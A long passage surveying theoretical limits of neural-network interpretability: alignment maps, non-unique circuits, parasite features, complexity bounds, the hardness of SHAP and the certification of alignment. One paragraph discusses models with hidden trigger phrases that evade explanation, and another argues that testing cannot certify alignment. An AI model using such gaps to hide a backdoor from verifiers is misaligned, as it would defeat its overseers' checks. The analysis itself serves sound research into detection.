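The alignment map is needed because a network may spread one variable over many neurons. Researchers usually train this map. In distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, gradient descent adjusts the map until the swaps have the predicted effects. High accuracy therefore means that a search for a match succeeded, and how strongly this counts as evidence depends on how many maps the search could choose from. The original method allowed only rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map.

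### Any algorithm fits

The theorem has five assumptions, which hold at least approximately for many networks.

| Assumption | How plausible is it? |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on). | True of text and digital images |
| No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. | Proved for transformers with random initial weights, with probability 1 and ignoring rounding |
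| At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output. | Can fail for large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own number, in the right order, with one to spare in each layer. | Likely for large networks and simple algorithms |
| The network gives the right answer for every input. | Roughly true if it has learned the task |

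Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map that matches it perfectly to the network. The match holds for every swap whose new values come from running real inputs, which is the kind researchers test.

The proof uses the fact that there are more real numbers than inputs. The network produces only countably many sets of activations, so we can choose a map in which each number on the new list is enough by itself to identify the complete set of activations. The number assigned to $L$ then determines not only $L$ but everything else about the input.

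After a swap between two different inputs, the edited list has one input's serial number in the place for $L$ and the other's everywhere else. No ordinary run produces such a list, so we can still choose which activations the inverse map assigns to it. The list identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output. By the third assumption, some activations make the network produce that output, and slightly different activations do too, so there are uncountably many to choose from. We assign different activations to each edited list, which keeps the map reversible. Working through the network layer by layer extends the argument to algorithms with several variables.

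This map is in effect a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. The match requires little of the network except that it can produce every output, and doesn't depend on how the network solves the task.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, the most powerful of which were reversible neural networks.

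Their first task was the one with two pairs, and the network had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm above dropped sharply in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores $L$ and $R$. With non-linear maps the drop disappeared, and accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy on a version of the network with random weights.

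The second task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", where the answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four language models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task, but the non-linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly to all four models before training, when their weights were random.

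The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task. They can still pass because the accuracy measure counts only runs with a swap, so the network doesn't have to get ordinary runs right. The maps had up to eight layers and trained on a million swaps, enough for a map to learn the task itself.

One algorithm for the two-pair task, which copies the first item and then works out the answer in a single step, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, but with 1.28 million it couldn't exceed 55% even on its training data. A perfect map probably exists here too, but is too complicated for the networks they used as maps.

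The successful maps worked on sentences that were not in their training data, so they had not simply memorised whole sentences, but the names in those sentences had appeared in training. When a further experiment with the 410-million-parameter model used test sentences with entirely new names, the map for the random model failed, while the map for the trained model remained perfect. This result is encouraging because it separates a model that can do the task from one that can't, even with a powerful map. However, it comes from one task and one size of model, and it can't show that the trained model uses this algorithm instead of another that would also work on new names.

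### Eighty-five circuits for one small network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to explanations of networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria in use. They tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

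Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways. In one, they looked for circuits that compute XOR when everything else is removed from the network, then asked which logic gate each neuron in the circuit could represent. In the other, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its variables under interchange interventions. In both searches, neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

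| What might have been unique | What the search found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly |
| The gates that a circuit's neurons represent | 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms tested match perfectly |
| The neurons that hold the algorithm's variables | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms together |

A neuron can represent more than one gate. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count any value above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2. Both interpretations can be consistent with the rest of the network if other neurons supply the information that each leaves out.

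Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the result, so the totals exaggerate how much the explanations differ. The match with two different algorithms is harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues found that they couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments by choosing the simplest. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

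Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

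Nobody can check every circuit in a large network, so we don't know how these numbers would change at that scale. Méloux and colleagues trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, searched only its small final layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each gives a valid circuit for the full network when joined to all the earlier layers. The researchers accept that language models might be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should explain why.

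### Linear maps and parasite features

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps. The proof uses a highly non-linear map, so the theorem no longer applies under this restriction. This reply assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store each variable along particular directions in activation space.

The Pythia experiments provide some evidence for the linear hypothesis. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the sentence task at around training step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose along with the model's performance, whereas the eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even they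 can learn part of the task.

Other cited studies found that networks store some information non-linearly, or in a way that is not simply linear. Language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can still isolate the circle, which lies in a plane, if two numbers represent the variable instead of one. But if a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear map may miss it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the algorithm.

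Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (2026). Such a variable, which they call a *parasite feature*, combines one direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output.

A small example shows how this works. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly without using any such variable. One of its activations, $c$, is 1 if the sum involves a carry and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses $c$. Another activation, $n$, is 0 for every input. If someone pushes $n$ above 1, the answer goes up by 10, and if someone pushes it below −1, the answer goes down by 10. Now take the linear map

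$$\phi(c, n) = (c,\; n - c), \qquad \phi^{-1}(u, w) = (u,\; w + u),$$

and swap the first number. A sum without a carry has the activations $(-1, 0)$, which the map rewrites as $(-1, 1)$. Replacing the first number with 1, from a sum with a carry, gives $(1, 1)$. The inverse map turns this into $(1, 2)$, so $n$ is now 2 and the answer goes up by 10. This is exactly what should happen if the network had a carry variable and we had switched it on. A swap in the other direction lowers the answer by 10, and a swap between two sums of the same kind changes nothing. The accuracy is 100%, although $c$ has no effect on the network's answers.

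Rotations are safer because they can't stretch distances. The best rotation in this example moves $n$ only to 1, which just misses the threshold. It would succeed if the threshold were 0.9.

*Parasite Features* proves a general theorem that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has two such directions and the inputs form tight enough clusters along the first. The two directions may be perpendicular and unrelated. The paper also proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

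They then looked for parasites in real language models. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the resulting numbers, so it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1B, they tested an absurd rule in which the verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". The model doesn't follow this rule, but swapping the subject's gender changed which verb form it gave the higher probability, as the rule predicts.

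The other case is more troubling because researchers had seriously proposed it. A standard benchmark for interpretability methods suggests that models might use a carry variable to add two-digit numbers. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which solves over 99% of such sums, but the slightly more flexible maps seemed to find it. For example, if the model is adding 27 and 64, replacing its carry value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Swaps of this kind often produced the predicted answer.

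To check whether the variable was real, the authors moved the activations within the two dimensions the map had picked out. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each sentence already lay in the region that produced its own verb form. The authors also deleted the two dimensions from the model, which reduced its accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, slightly more than deleting two random dimensions did.

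That is strong evidence that the model doesn't depend on this "carry variable", but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The model might also have a real carry variable in a non-linear form. Using the same direction, the researchers could also change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense if the direction represents a carry.

### An older dispute about probes

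Researchers had already argued about how powerful a probe should be when it reads a variable, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. If no two inputs have the same activations, the activations identify the input, so a powerful enough probe could recover any variable that depends on the input, even from a random network. A weak probe could miss a variable that the network stores in a complicated way. Even when a probe recovers a variable, that doesn't show that the network uses it, as with $c$ in the addition example.

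Causal abstraction was meant to solve the last problem by changing the activations instead of only reading them. Sutter and colleagues argue that the question of how powerful the tool should be now applies to the alignment map. The literature on probes never settled that question, but it produced two replies that also apply to alignment maps.

One option is to penalise complexity, for instance by reporting the accuracy of the match at each level of complexity, or by measuring the length of the shortest description of the probe. This assumes that a network stores the variables it uses in a form that is simple to read. Pythia-410M fits the assumption fairly well. As training went on, maps with only one or two layers became enough for a perfect match, so the complexity needed for a match was more informative about the model than the accuracy was. But researchers have no principled way to weigh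 accuracy against complexity. If a linear map gets 90% and a two-layer map gets 99%, they have no theory for deciding which result to believe.

The other reply is to run the same analysis on a random network and compare the results. This assumes that a random network doesn't run the algorithm, so any success there comes from the map. The comparison reveals the problem with the eight-layer maps on familiar names, since they score nearly 100% on both kinds of network. It is less likely to reveal parasite features. The directions for gender and for singular verbs in Pythia-1B presumably come from training, so a random network would probably score worse, and the parasite would look real. A difference in scores also doesn't show that the explanation is unique, since several algorithms might all match the trained network better than the random one.

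### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

If one network has many valid explanations, researchers could ask only whether two networks have the same ones, instead of choosing between them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other.

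The test compares two models by making variants of each, altering parts outside the circuit for the task, which shouldn't change how the model does the task. It then checks whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other model, where resemblance means that a linear function can predict one set of activations from the other. If the two models work the same way, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

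Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and turned each into 100 different transformers. Scores were high between transformers built from the same program. Scores averaged 0.43 between transformers built from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting transformers, so the test also picked up broad similarities between algorithms.

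On the task with Ana and Ben, similarity scores averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in them. If the score is right, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than 17 times as large.

The test has the same problems as before. Someone must first find a circuit to know which parts are safe to alter, and the result may depend on which of several valid circuits they find. The test also measures similarity with linear functions, so it relies on the same hypothesis as linear alignment maps. Sun and Toneva prove that the distance between two explanations is at most the distance between the models' activations, plus some error terms and a measure of how widely the networks that implement each explanation can differ. If alignment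 maps are unrestricted, this last measure can be so large that the bound is useless. Even a perfect score would show only that the two models work alike, and an explanation that is wrong for the small model would be equally wrong for the large one.

### Settling for prediction and control

Perhaps an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss but don't fully endorse, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

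A similar exchange took place over what Makelov and colleagues called interpretability illusions. They showed that a swap can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, and argued that the resulting explanation misrepresents the network. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that people can still use the explanation to predict and manipulate the network's behaviour.

This reply assumes nothing about how networks encode information, but it requires the researcher to specify which predictions matter, because an explanation can get one set right and another wrong. The map for the random Pythia model predicted the effects of swaps almost perfectly for familiar names and failed for new ones. The carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B gives people some control over the model's answers. But if the model needed this variable for addition, removing it should have caused many more mistakes, and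 it caused hardly any.

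## Can a short explanation match a large model everywhere?

An explanation can predict some of a network's behaviour and fail on the rest, as the carry variable did. Requiring the explanation to be right about everything would avoid this problem. Every model has such an explanation, because its own code and weights count as one, but a short one exists only if a short program could reproduce all of the model's behaviour. Even when a short explanation exists, finding it or checking it may take too long.

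### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has very low complexity, because the Python program `print("01"*10**6)` is 17 characters long. A record of two million coin flips almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of $n$ bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Switching to another programming language changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount. No program can calculate the complexity of every string, but the length of any program that produces a string is an upper limit on that string's complexity.

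Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model $f$ for every input. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that approximates the model, and proves that if $K(g)$ is smaller than $K(f)$ by more than a fixed amount, the two functions differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

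This result nearly restates the definition. It concerns the complexity of the function the model computes, not the number of weights. For example, a network with a billion weights that has only learned to tell odd numbers from even ones has a very short exact explanation.

A short exact description can also be useless to a reader. Suppose a developer trains a model by having it play a board game against itself. The rules, the training code and the random seed are a complete description of the model, because anyone could rerun the training and get the same weights. But a reader couldn't use them to learn why the model made a particular move.

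### One wrong output somewhere

Rao's theorem guarantees only that a short explanation will differ from the large model on at least one input, by at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a model that reports probabilities to six decimal places, that difference is one millionth. The theorem also doesn't show which input. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is more informative because it produces two models that share an explanation but differ in the property the user asked about.

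The error may fall on an input that never occurs. Suppose a model follows a simple rule for all ordinary text but gives arbitrary answers to ten thousand meaningless strings. An exact explanation has to list those answers, but someone who knows only the rule may never see it fail. Rao states that the average error over the inputs that occur in practice must also be above zero, but this is wrong when some inputs have probability zero. For example, if only one input ever occurs, a constant function can match the model perfectly.

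This reply is less reassuring if somebody might search for the rare inputs. A model with a hidden trigger phrase behaves normally on almost all text, and an attacker who knows the phrase can use it at any time. But an explanation misses the trigger because the phrase is hard to find, not because the explanation has to be short, since "normal, except after this phrase" is barely longer than "normal".

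For some functions, any short explanation is wrong for a large share of inputs. With 20 yes-or-no features, a full table of a model's answers has about a million entries. A counting argument shows that for nearly every such table, any explanation shorter than 180,000 bits is wrong for at least a quarter of the entries. (Rao states this for explanations almost as long as the table, but the proof works only up to about 18% of its length.) However, nearly every table looks like a list of coin flips, and training on part of it would not help to predict the rest, so models that do well on new data are exceptions.

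Rao also describes how to approximate any model whose output changes at a limited rate by dividing the inputs into a grid and recording one output per cell. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. To keep every error within 0.1, the grid needs 64 cells for two features and about a trillion for ten. An explanation that doesn't use a grid might be shorter. One number is enough to cover all inputs within 0.1 of a given input, which is why local explanations can be so brief, but a loan applicant couldn't tell from that number which way to change their features.

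### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. They prove that four conditions can't all hold together:

- The environment is complex, so no short program gets from a question to the right answer.
- The model performs well.
- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can calculate from it the model's probability for every answer.

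Interpretability is hard to define, so they replace it with shortness, which they consider necessary for interpretability but not sufficient.

For a question $x$ with the right answer $y$, let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to $y$, and let $C(y \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that turns $x$ into $y$. Let $\ell(x)$ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to $x$. Apart from a logarithmic term and a constant, the result is

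$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 Q(Y \mid X)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(X)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(Y \mid X)\bigr].$$

The first term measures poor performance and is zero if the model is always certain of the right answer. The inequality holds because a program can use the explanation to calculate the model's probabilities, and then needs only about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ more bits to pick out the right answer. The explanation and those bits are together enough to produce the answer from the question, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does this.

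No short rule turns the name of a country into the name of its capital. If a model always gives the correct capital, the first term is zero, so the explanation of its answer for France must contain about as much information as the word "Paris". If the right answer is instead a list of a thousand fresh coin flips, even the best model has a first term of 1,000 bits, and one sentence can explain that model completely. The inequality therefore constrains explanations only when answers are predictable, but not by any short rule.

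Even then, the inequality sets only a weak lower limit on the explanation's length. A program can always print the answer directly, so $C(y \mid x)$ is never much more than the length of the answer. The inequality therefore never requires the explanation for one question to be much longer than the answer, and for a yes-or-no classifier it requires nothing. It can require more of an explanation for the whole model if we treat many questions as one long question. For example, an explanation of a model that knows 200 capitals has to contain all 200.

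Suzuki and Wang would give up complete faithfulness, because developers usually can't simplify the environment and users want both good performance and a readable explanation. If a simple surrogate model is good enough to replace the original, developers can give up some performance instead. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. This is sensible advice, but users of the common methods never had complete faithfulness to give up, since nobody can recompute a model's outputs from ten SHAP scores.

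The theorem does not limit partial explanations. The statement "This model never approves an applicant with an income below £10,000" is short and could be exactly true of a very complex model, but someone has to check that it is true.

### Exact Shapley values

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the required time grows with the size of the input. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ steps for an input of size $n$. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. An example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables. An algorithm can quickly check a proposed assignment, even though finding one that meets every condition may be hard.

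3-SAT is also *NP-complete*, meaning it is in NP and a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as counting how many assignments satisfy a 3-SAT formula. A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that with independent features, computing a model's exact SHAP scores is as hard as computing its average output, up to polynomial factors. The scores are at least as hard to compute as the average because, by completeness, subtracting their sum from the model's output gives the average.

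The other direction uses averages to recover the scores. If we fix each feature at its value in $x$ with some probability, independently of the others, and otherwise draw it at random, the average output is a weighted average of $v(S)$ over all sets $S$. In the OR example at $(1,0)$, the four values of $v$ are 3/4, 1, 1/2 and 1, and a probability of one half gives their plain average, 13/16. Changing the probability changes the weights, so with $n$ features, $n+1$ different probabilities give enough linear equations to find the total of $v(S)$ for each size of $S$. Repeating this with one yes-or-no feature held first at 1 and then at 0 gives that feature's score.

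| How the features are distributed | Model | Exact SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | Linear regression, decision trees | Polynomial time |
| Independently | Logistic regression, networks with sigmoid units | #P-hard |
| Linked through one shared cause (naive Bayes) | Linear regression, logistic regression | Intractable |
| As in the dataset itself | Decision trees | #P-hard |

When features are independent, scores are easy to compute for decision trees because a tree's average output is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. The score for a sum of models is the sum of their scores, so scores are also easy to compute for the raw output of a boosted set of trees. Logistic regression only applies an S-shaped curve to the output of a linear model, but that curve makes the exact average hard to compute.

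The last row of the table is about conditional SHAP. Marginal SHAP with a list of rows of background data stays tractable for trees, because one can use each data row as a separate baseline and average the results. Even when exact marginal scores are hard to compute, sampling can estimate them. If a model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, averaging 10,000 randomly sampled contributions estimates a marginal score with a standard error of at most 0.01, however complex the model is.

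### Small reasons and small circuits

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They call a set of features a *sufficient reason* if its values guarantee the prediction. The abductive explanations described earlier are sufficient reasons from which no feature can be dropped.

| Question about one prediction | Decision tree | Single linear unit | Neural network |
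|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ features change the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs give the output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For problems in coNP, one can quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer. A problem in $\Sigma_2^p$ typically asks whether some choice works against every possible response, such as whether some set of features guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take.

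It is easy to find a sufficient reason for a decision tree's prediction from which no feature can be dropped. An algorithm starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one that isn't needed to guarantee the prediction. But finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete, even for a single decision tree, the usual example of a readable model.

The results for networks depend on the fact that rectified linear units can imitate logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, $\max(0, 1-x)$ is NOT and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is AND, so we can quickly turn a logical formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. If the network outputs 0 for some input, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no input gives 1. By checking whether the empty set is a sufficient reason, we can therefore tell whether the formula can ever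 be true.

The same construction makes circuits hard to check. A circuit consisting of the output unit alone always answers 0, so it matches the whole network only if the formula is never true. Checking whether a circuit matches a network on every yes-or-no input is therefore coNP-complete. Deciding whether some circuit with at most $k$ units matches everywhere is at least that hard, and belongs to $\Sigma_2^p$. If the circuit has to match only on a given list of inputs, checking it is easy and the search is in NP, but the result covers only that list.

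Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are intractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) nevertheless presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A label such as "NP-complete" records a proved relation between problems, but concluding that no polynomial-time algorithm exists requires an unproved conjecture. The conjecture that P differs from NP is enough for the #P-hard cases of SHAP, the hard questions in Barceló and colleagues' table, and the circuit check. It covers the #P-hard cases because a fast way to count solutions would also show whether there are any. Whether P differs from NP was still an open problem on 3 December 2026, according to the Computational Complexity blog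 post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

Some comparisons between kinds of model depend on further conjectures. Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest sufficient reason is harder to find for networks than for trees, assuming that $\Sigma_2^p$ is strictly larger than NP. They also show that some questions are harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, assuming that the levels of the W(Maj) hierarchy of complexity classes are all different. The theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang don't depend on any of these conjectures.

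None of these results assumes the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It held that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and both algorithms also count the solutions. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow points out that the consequences researchers had drawn from the hypothesis may still be true, even though this argument for them no longer holds.

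The refutation removes a reason to think that the hard cases of finding explanations take exponential time, but it doesn't provide a faster way to analyse networks in general. A network with 100 yes-or-no features has $2^{100}$ possible inputs. If it has a million internal units, the standard translation into 3-SAT uses at least a million variables, and the new algorithm could take far longer on that formula than trying every input. Fortnow makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, where the translation also creates too many variables.

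OpenAI's algorithm gives no practical speed-up even for 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

Another result from autumn 2026 comes closer to the hardness of exact SHAP but doesn't settle it. Anthropic proved that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, which is as hard to compute as anything in #P. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, ordinary programs can use other operations, so it remains unknown whether they can solve #P problems in polynomial time.

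### Certifying alignment for every input

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned can finish in polynomial time without sometimes certifying a misaligned system or rejecting an aligned one. Agarwal gives two separate reasons for this, both assuming a mathematical definition of alignment that covers every possible input.

One obstacle is computational. Checking whether a network of rectified linear units satisfies even a simple property is NP-hard, so no procedure can be both fast and always right unless P = NP. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that always gives the right answer, however long it takes and even if P = NP. Agarwal notes that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision.

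The other reason is that a fast procedure can run only a limited number of tests. Suppose a system takes inputs between 0 and 1, outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same results on every test outside that gap. If no test falls inside it, a tester who must never certify a misaligned system has to reject both. This is the two-model argument with test results in place of an explanation.

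That argument applies only to procedures that test the system from outside. A verifier who can read the threshold sees that 0.04 is less than 0.05 and certifies the system immediately. Agarwal maintains that the limit on testing would remain even if P equaled NP. This is true for testers, but if P equaled NP, a verifier could quickly check many properties of a network from its weights. Because interpretability looks inside the model, the computational limit is the relevant one for it.

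Agarwal illustrates the conflict with a small trained network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, that is supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A fast method that calculates guaranteed bounds on the output certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for the larger regions tested, which covered 64% or more. The network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may actually break the rule somewhere.

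An exact check would be easy here. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 regions. The network is linear within each region, so its lowest output in the square occurs at a corner of one of these regions. Checking the corners would settle the question, although the problem is NP-hard for networks in general.

NP-hardness applies to algorithms that must work for every network in a class. The hard cases in the proofs are networks built to encode logical formulas, and training may not produce similar networks. Solvers for 3-SAT and related problems often succeed on large practical examples for a similar reason. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a new algorithm will never beat the standard practical method. Agarwal considers exact verification practical for moderate-sized components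 such as embedded controllers, despite its exponential worst-case running time.

Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and suggest looking for properties of a model that better predict how hard it is to interpret in practice. Developers could then favour models with those properties. If an exact solver finishes, its result holds for that network regardless of the worst case. But nothing guarantees that a large language model is an easy case, and a solver that runs out of time gives the developer no answer.

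## What can be guaranteed by querying the model?

Querying a model can guarantee how it behaves near one input, as long as only a few features change at once or the user accepts a guarantee that covers most changes rather than all. The impossibility theorem about attributions doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to users who see nothing but the attribution scores. However, a guarantee about behaviour doesn't explain why the model behaves that way.

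### Looking for a response at random

Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test of whether a model responds to a feature. The response is the model's output minus its output at the original input. Suppose the feature can rise by up to $d$, and either the model doesn't respond at all or its response reaches at least $e$ somewhere in that range. The user tries $n$ random values in the range and answers "it responds" if any response is above 0.

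The test relies on a known limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. If the response reaches $e$ at some point, it must stay above 0 for a distance of $e/L$ on each side. That stretch takes up a share $2e/(Ld)$ of the range, so the chance that at least one query lands in it is

$$\mathrm{Sens} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2e}{Ld}\right)^n.$$

The specificity is 1, because a model that doesn't respond can't produce a response above 0. (The main text of the paper describes a test that looks for outputs above $e$. That version would always miss a model whose response peaks at exactly $e$, and the proof in the appendix uses 0.)

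If $L = 1$, $e = 0.01$ and $d = 0.05$, each query has a 0.4 chance of success, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. If $p$ features can change together, the stretch becomes a cube and the chance per query falls to $0.4^p$. For ten features that is about 0.0001, so 90% sensitivity takes about 22,000 queries, rising to about 210 million for twenty features.

Even these figures are too low for some models, because the proof assumes that the peak lies away from the edge of the range. For example, a model's response might stay at 0 until its one feature has risen by 0.04, then climb with slope 1 to reach 0.01 at the end of the range. The response is above 0 in only a fifth of the range, so the user needs 11 queries. With $p$ features, the peak can be in a corner of the range, where each query has a $0.2^p$ chance of finding a response above 0.

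Evenly spaced queries also work better than random ones here. If the user divides the range into thirds and queries the middle of each, every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a query. That is less than $e/L = 0.01$, so three queries are certain to find the response. Such a grid needs $3^p$ queries for $p$ features.

| Features that change together | Random queries, peak away from the edge | Random queries, peak in a corner | Grid | Minimum for any test |
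|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 22 million | 59,049 | 920 |
| 20 | 210 million | 220 trillion | 3.5 billion | 940,000 |

The grid column is for finding the response with certainty, and the other columns are for 90% sensitivity. The minimum comes from a second theorem in the appendix, which covers tests that choose each query based on earlier answers and can also use the gradient. Exponential growth is therefore unavoidable if the user knows only $L$.

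A guarantee would take too many queries for an input the size of a prompt. With 100 features the minimum is already about $10^{30}$ queries, and a language model represents each token of its prompt by thousands of numbers. The user could replace whole tokens instead. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, allows 50 million ways to replace one token, which someone might pay to check, but about $10^{15}$ ways to replace two. Assuming a limit on how fast the output changes helps little with text, because inserting "not" should change the output a lot.

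$L$ is also often intractable to compute and difficult to approximate, as Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. Queries can't determine it, because the steepest part of the function may lie between the queried points. A guess that is too low gives false reassurance, and a cautious guess requires many more queries. Raising $L$ from 1 to 10 increases the number needed for ten features from 22,000 to about $2 \times 10^{14}$.

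Real networks respond slightly to almost everything, so a test that counts any response above 0 would nearly always be positive. A user can raise the threshold to 0.005 to ignore responses up to that size. This halves the range of values in which a query can detect a response, so the one-feature test needs 11 queries instead of 5.

For a few features, this test is still far better than an attribution. Knowing $L$ doesn't fix SHAP or integrated gradients, because the rising and falling kinked lines that both scored 0 never have a slope steeper than 1. But the test doesn't show how the model uses a feature. It might show that an X-ray classifier responds to a watermark, but not whether the network uses the mark as a sign of a particular hospital or only as a bright patch.

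### Soft stability

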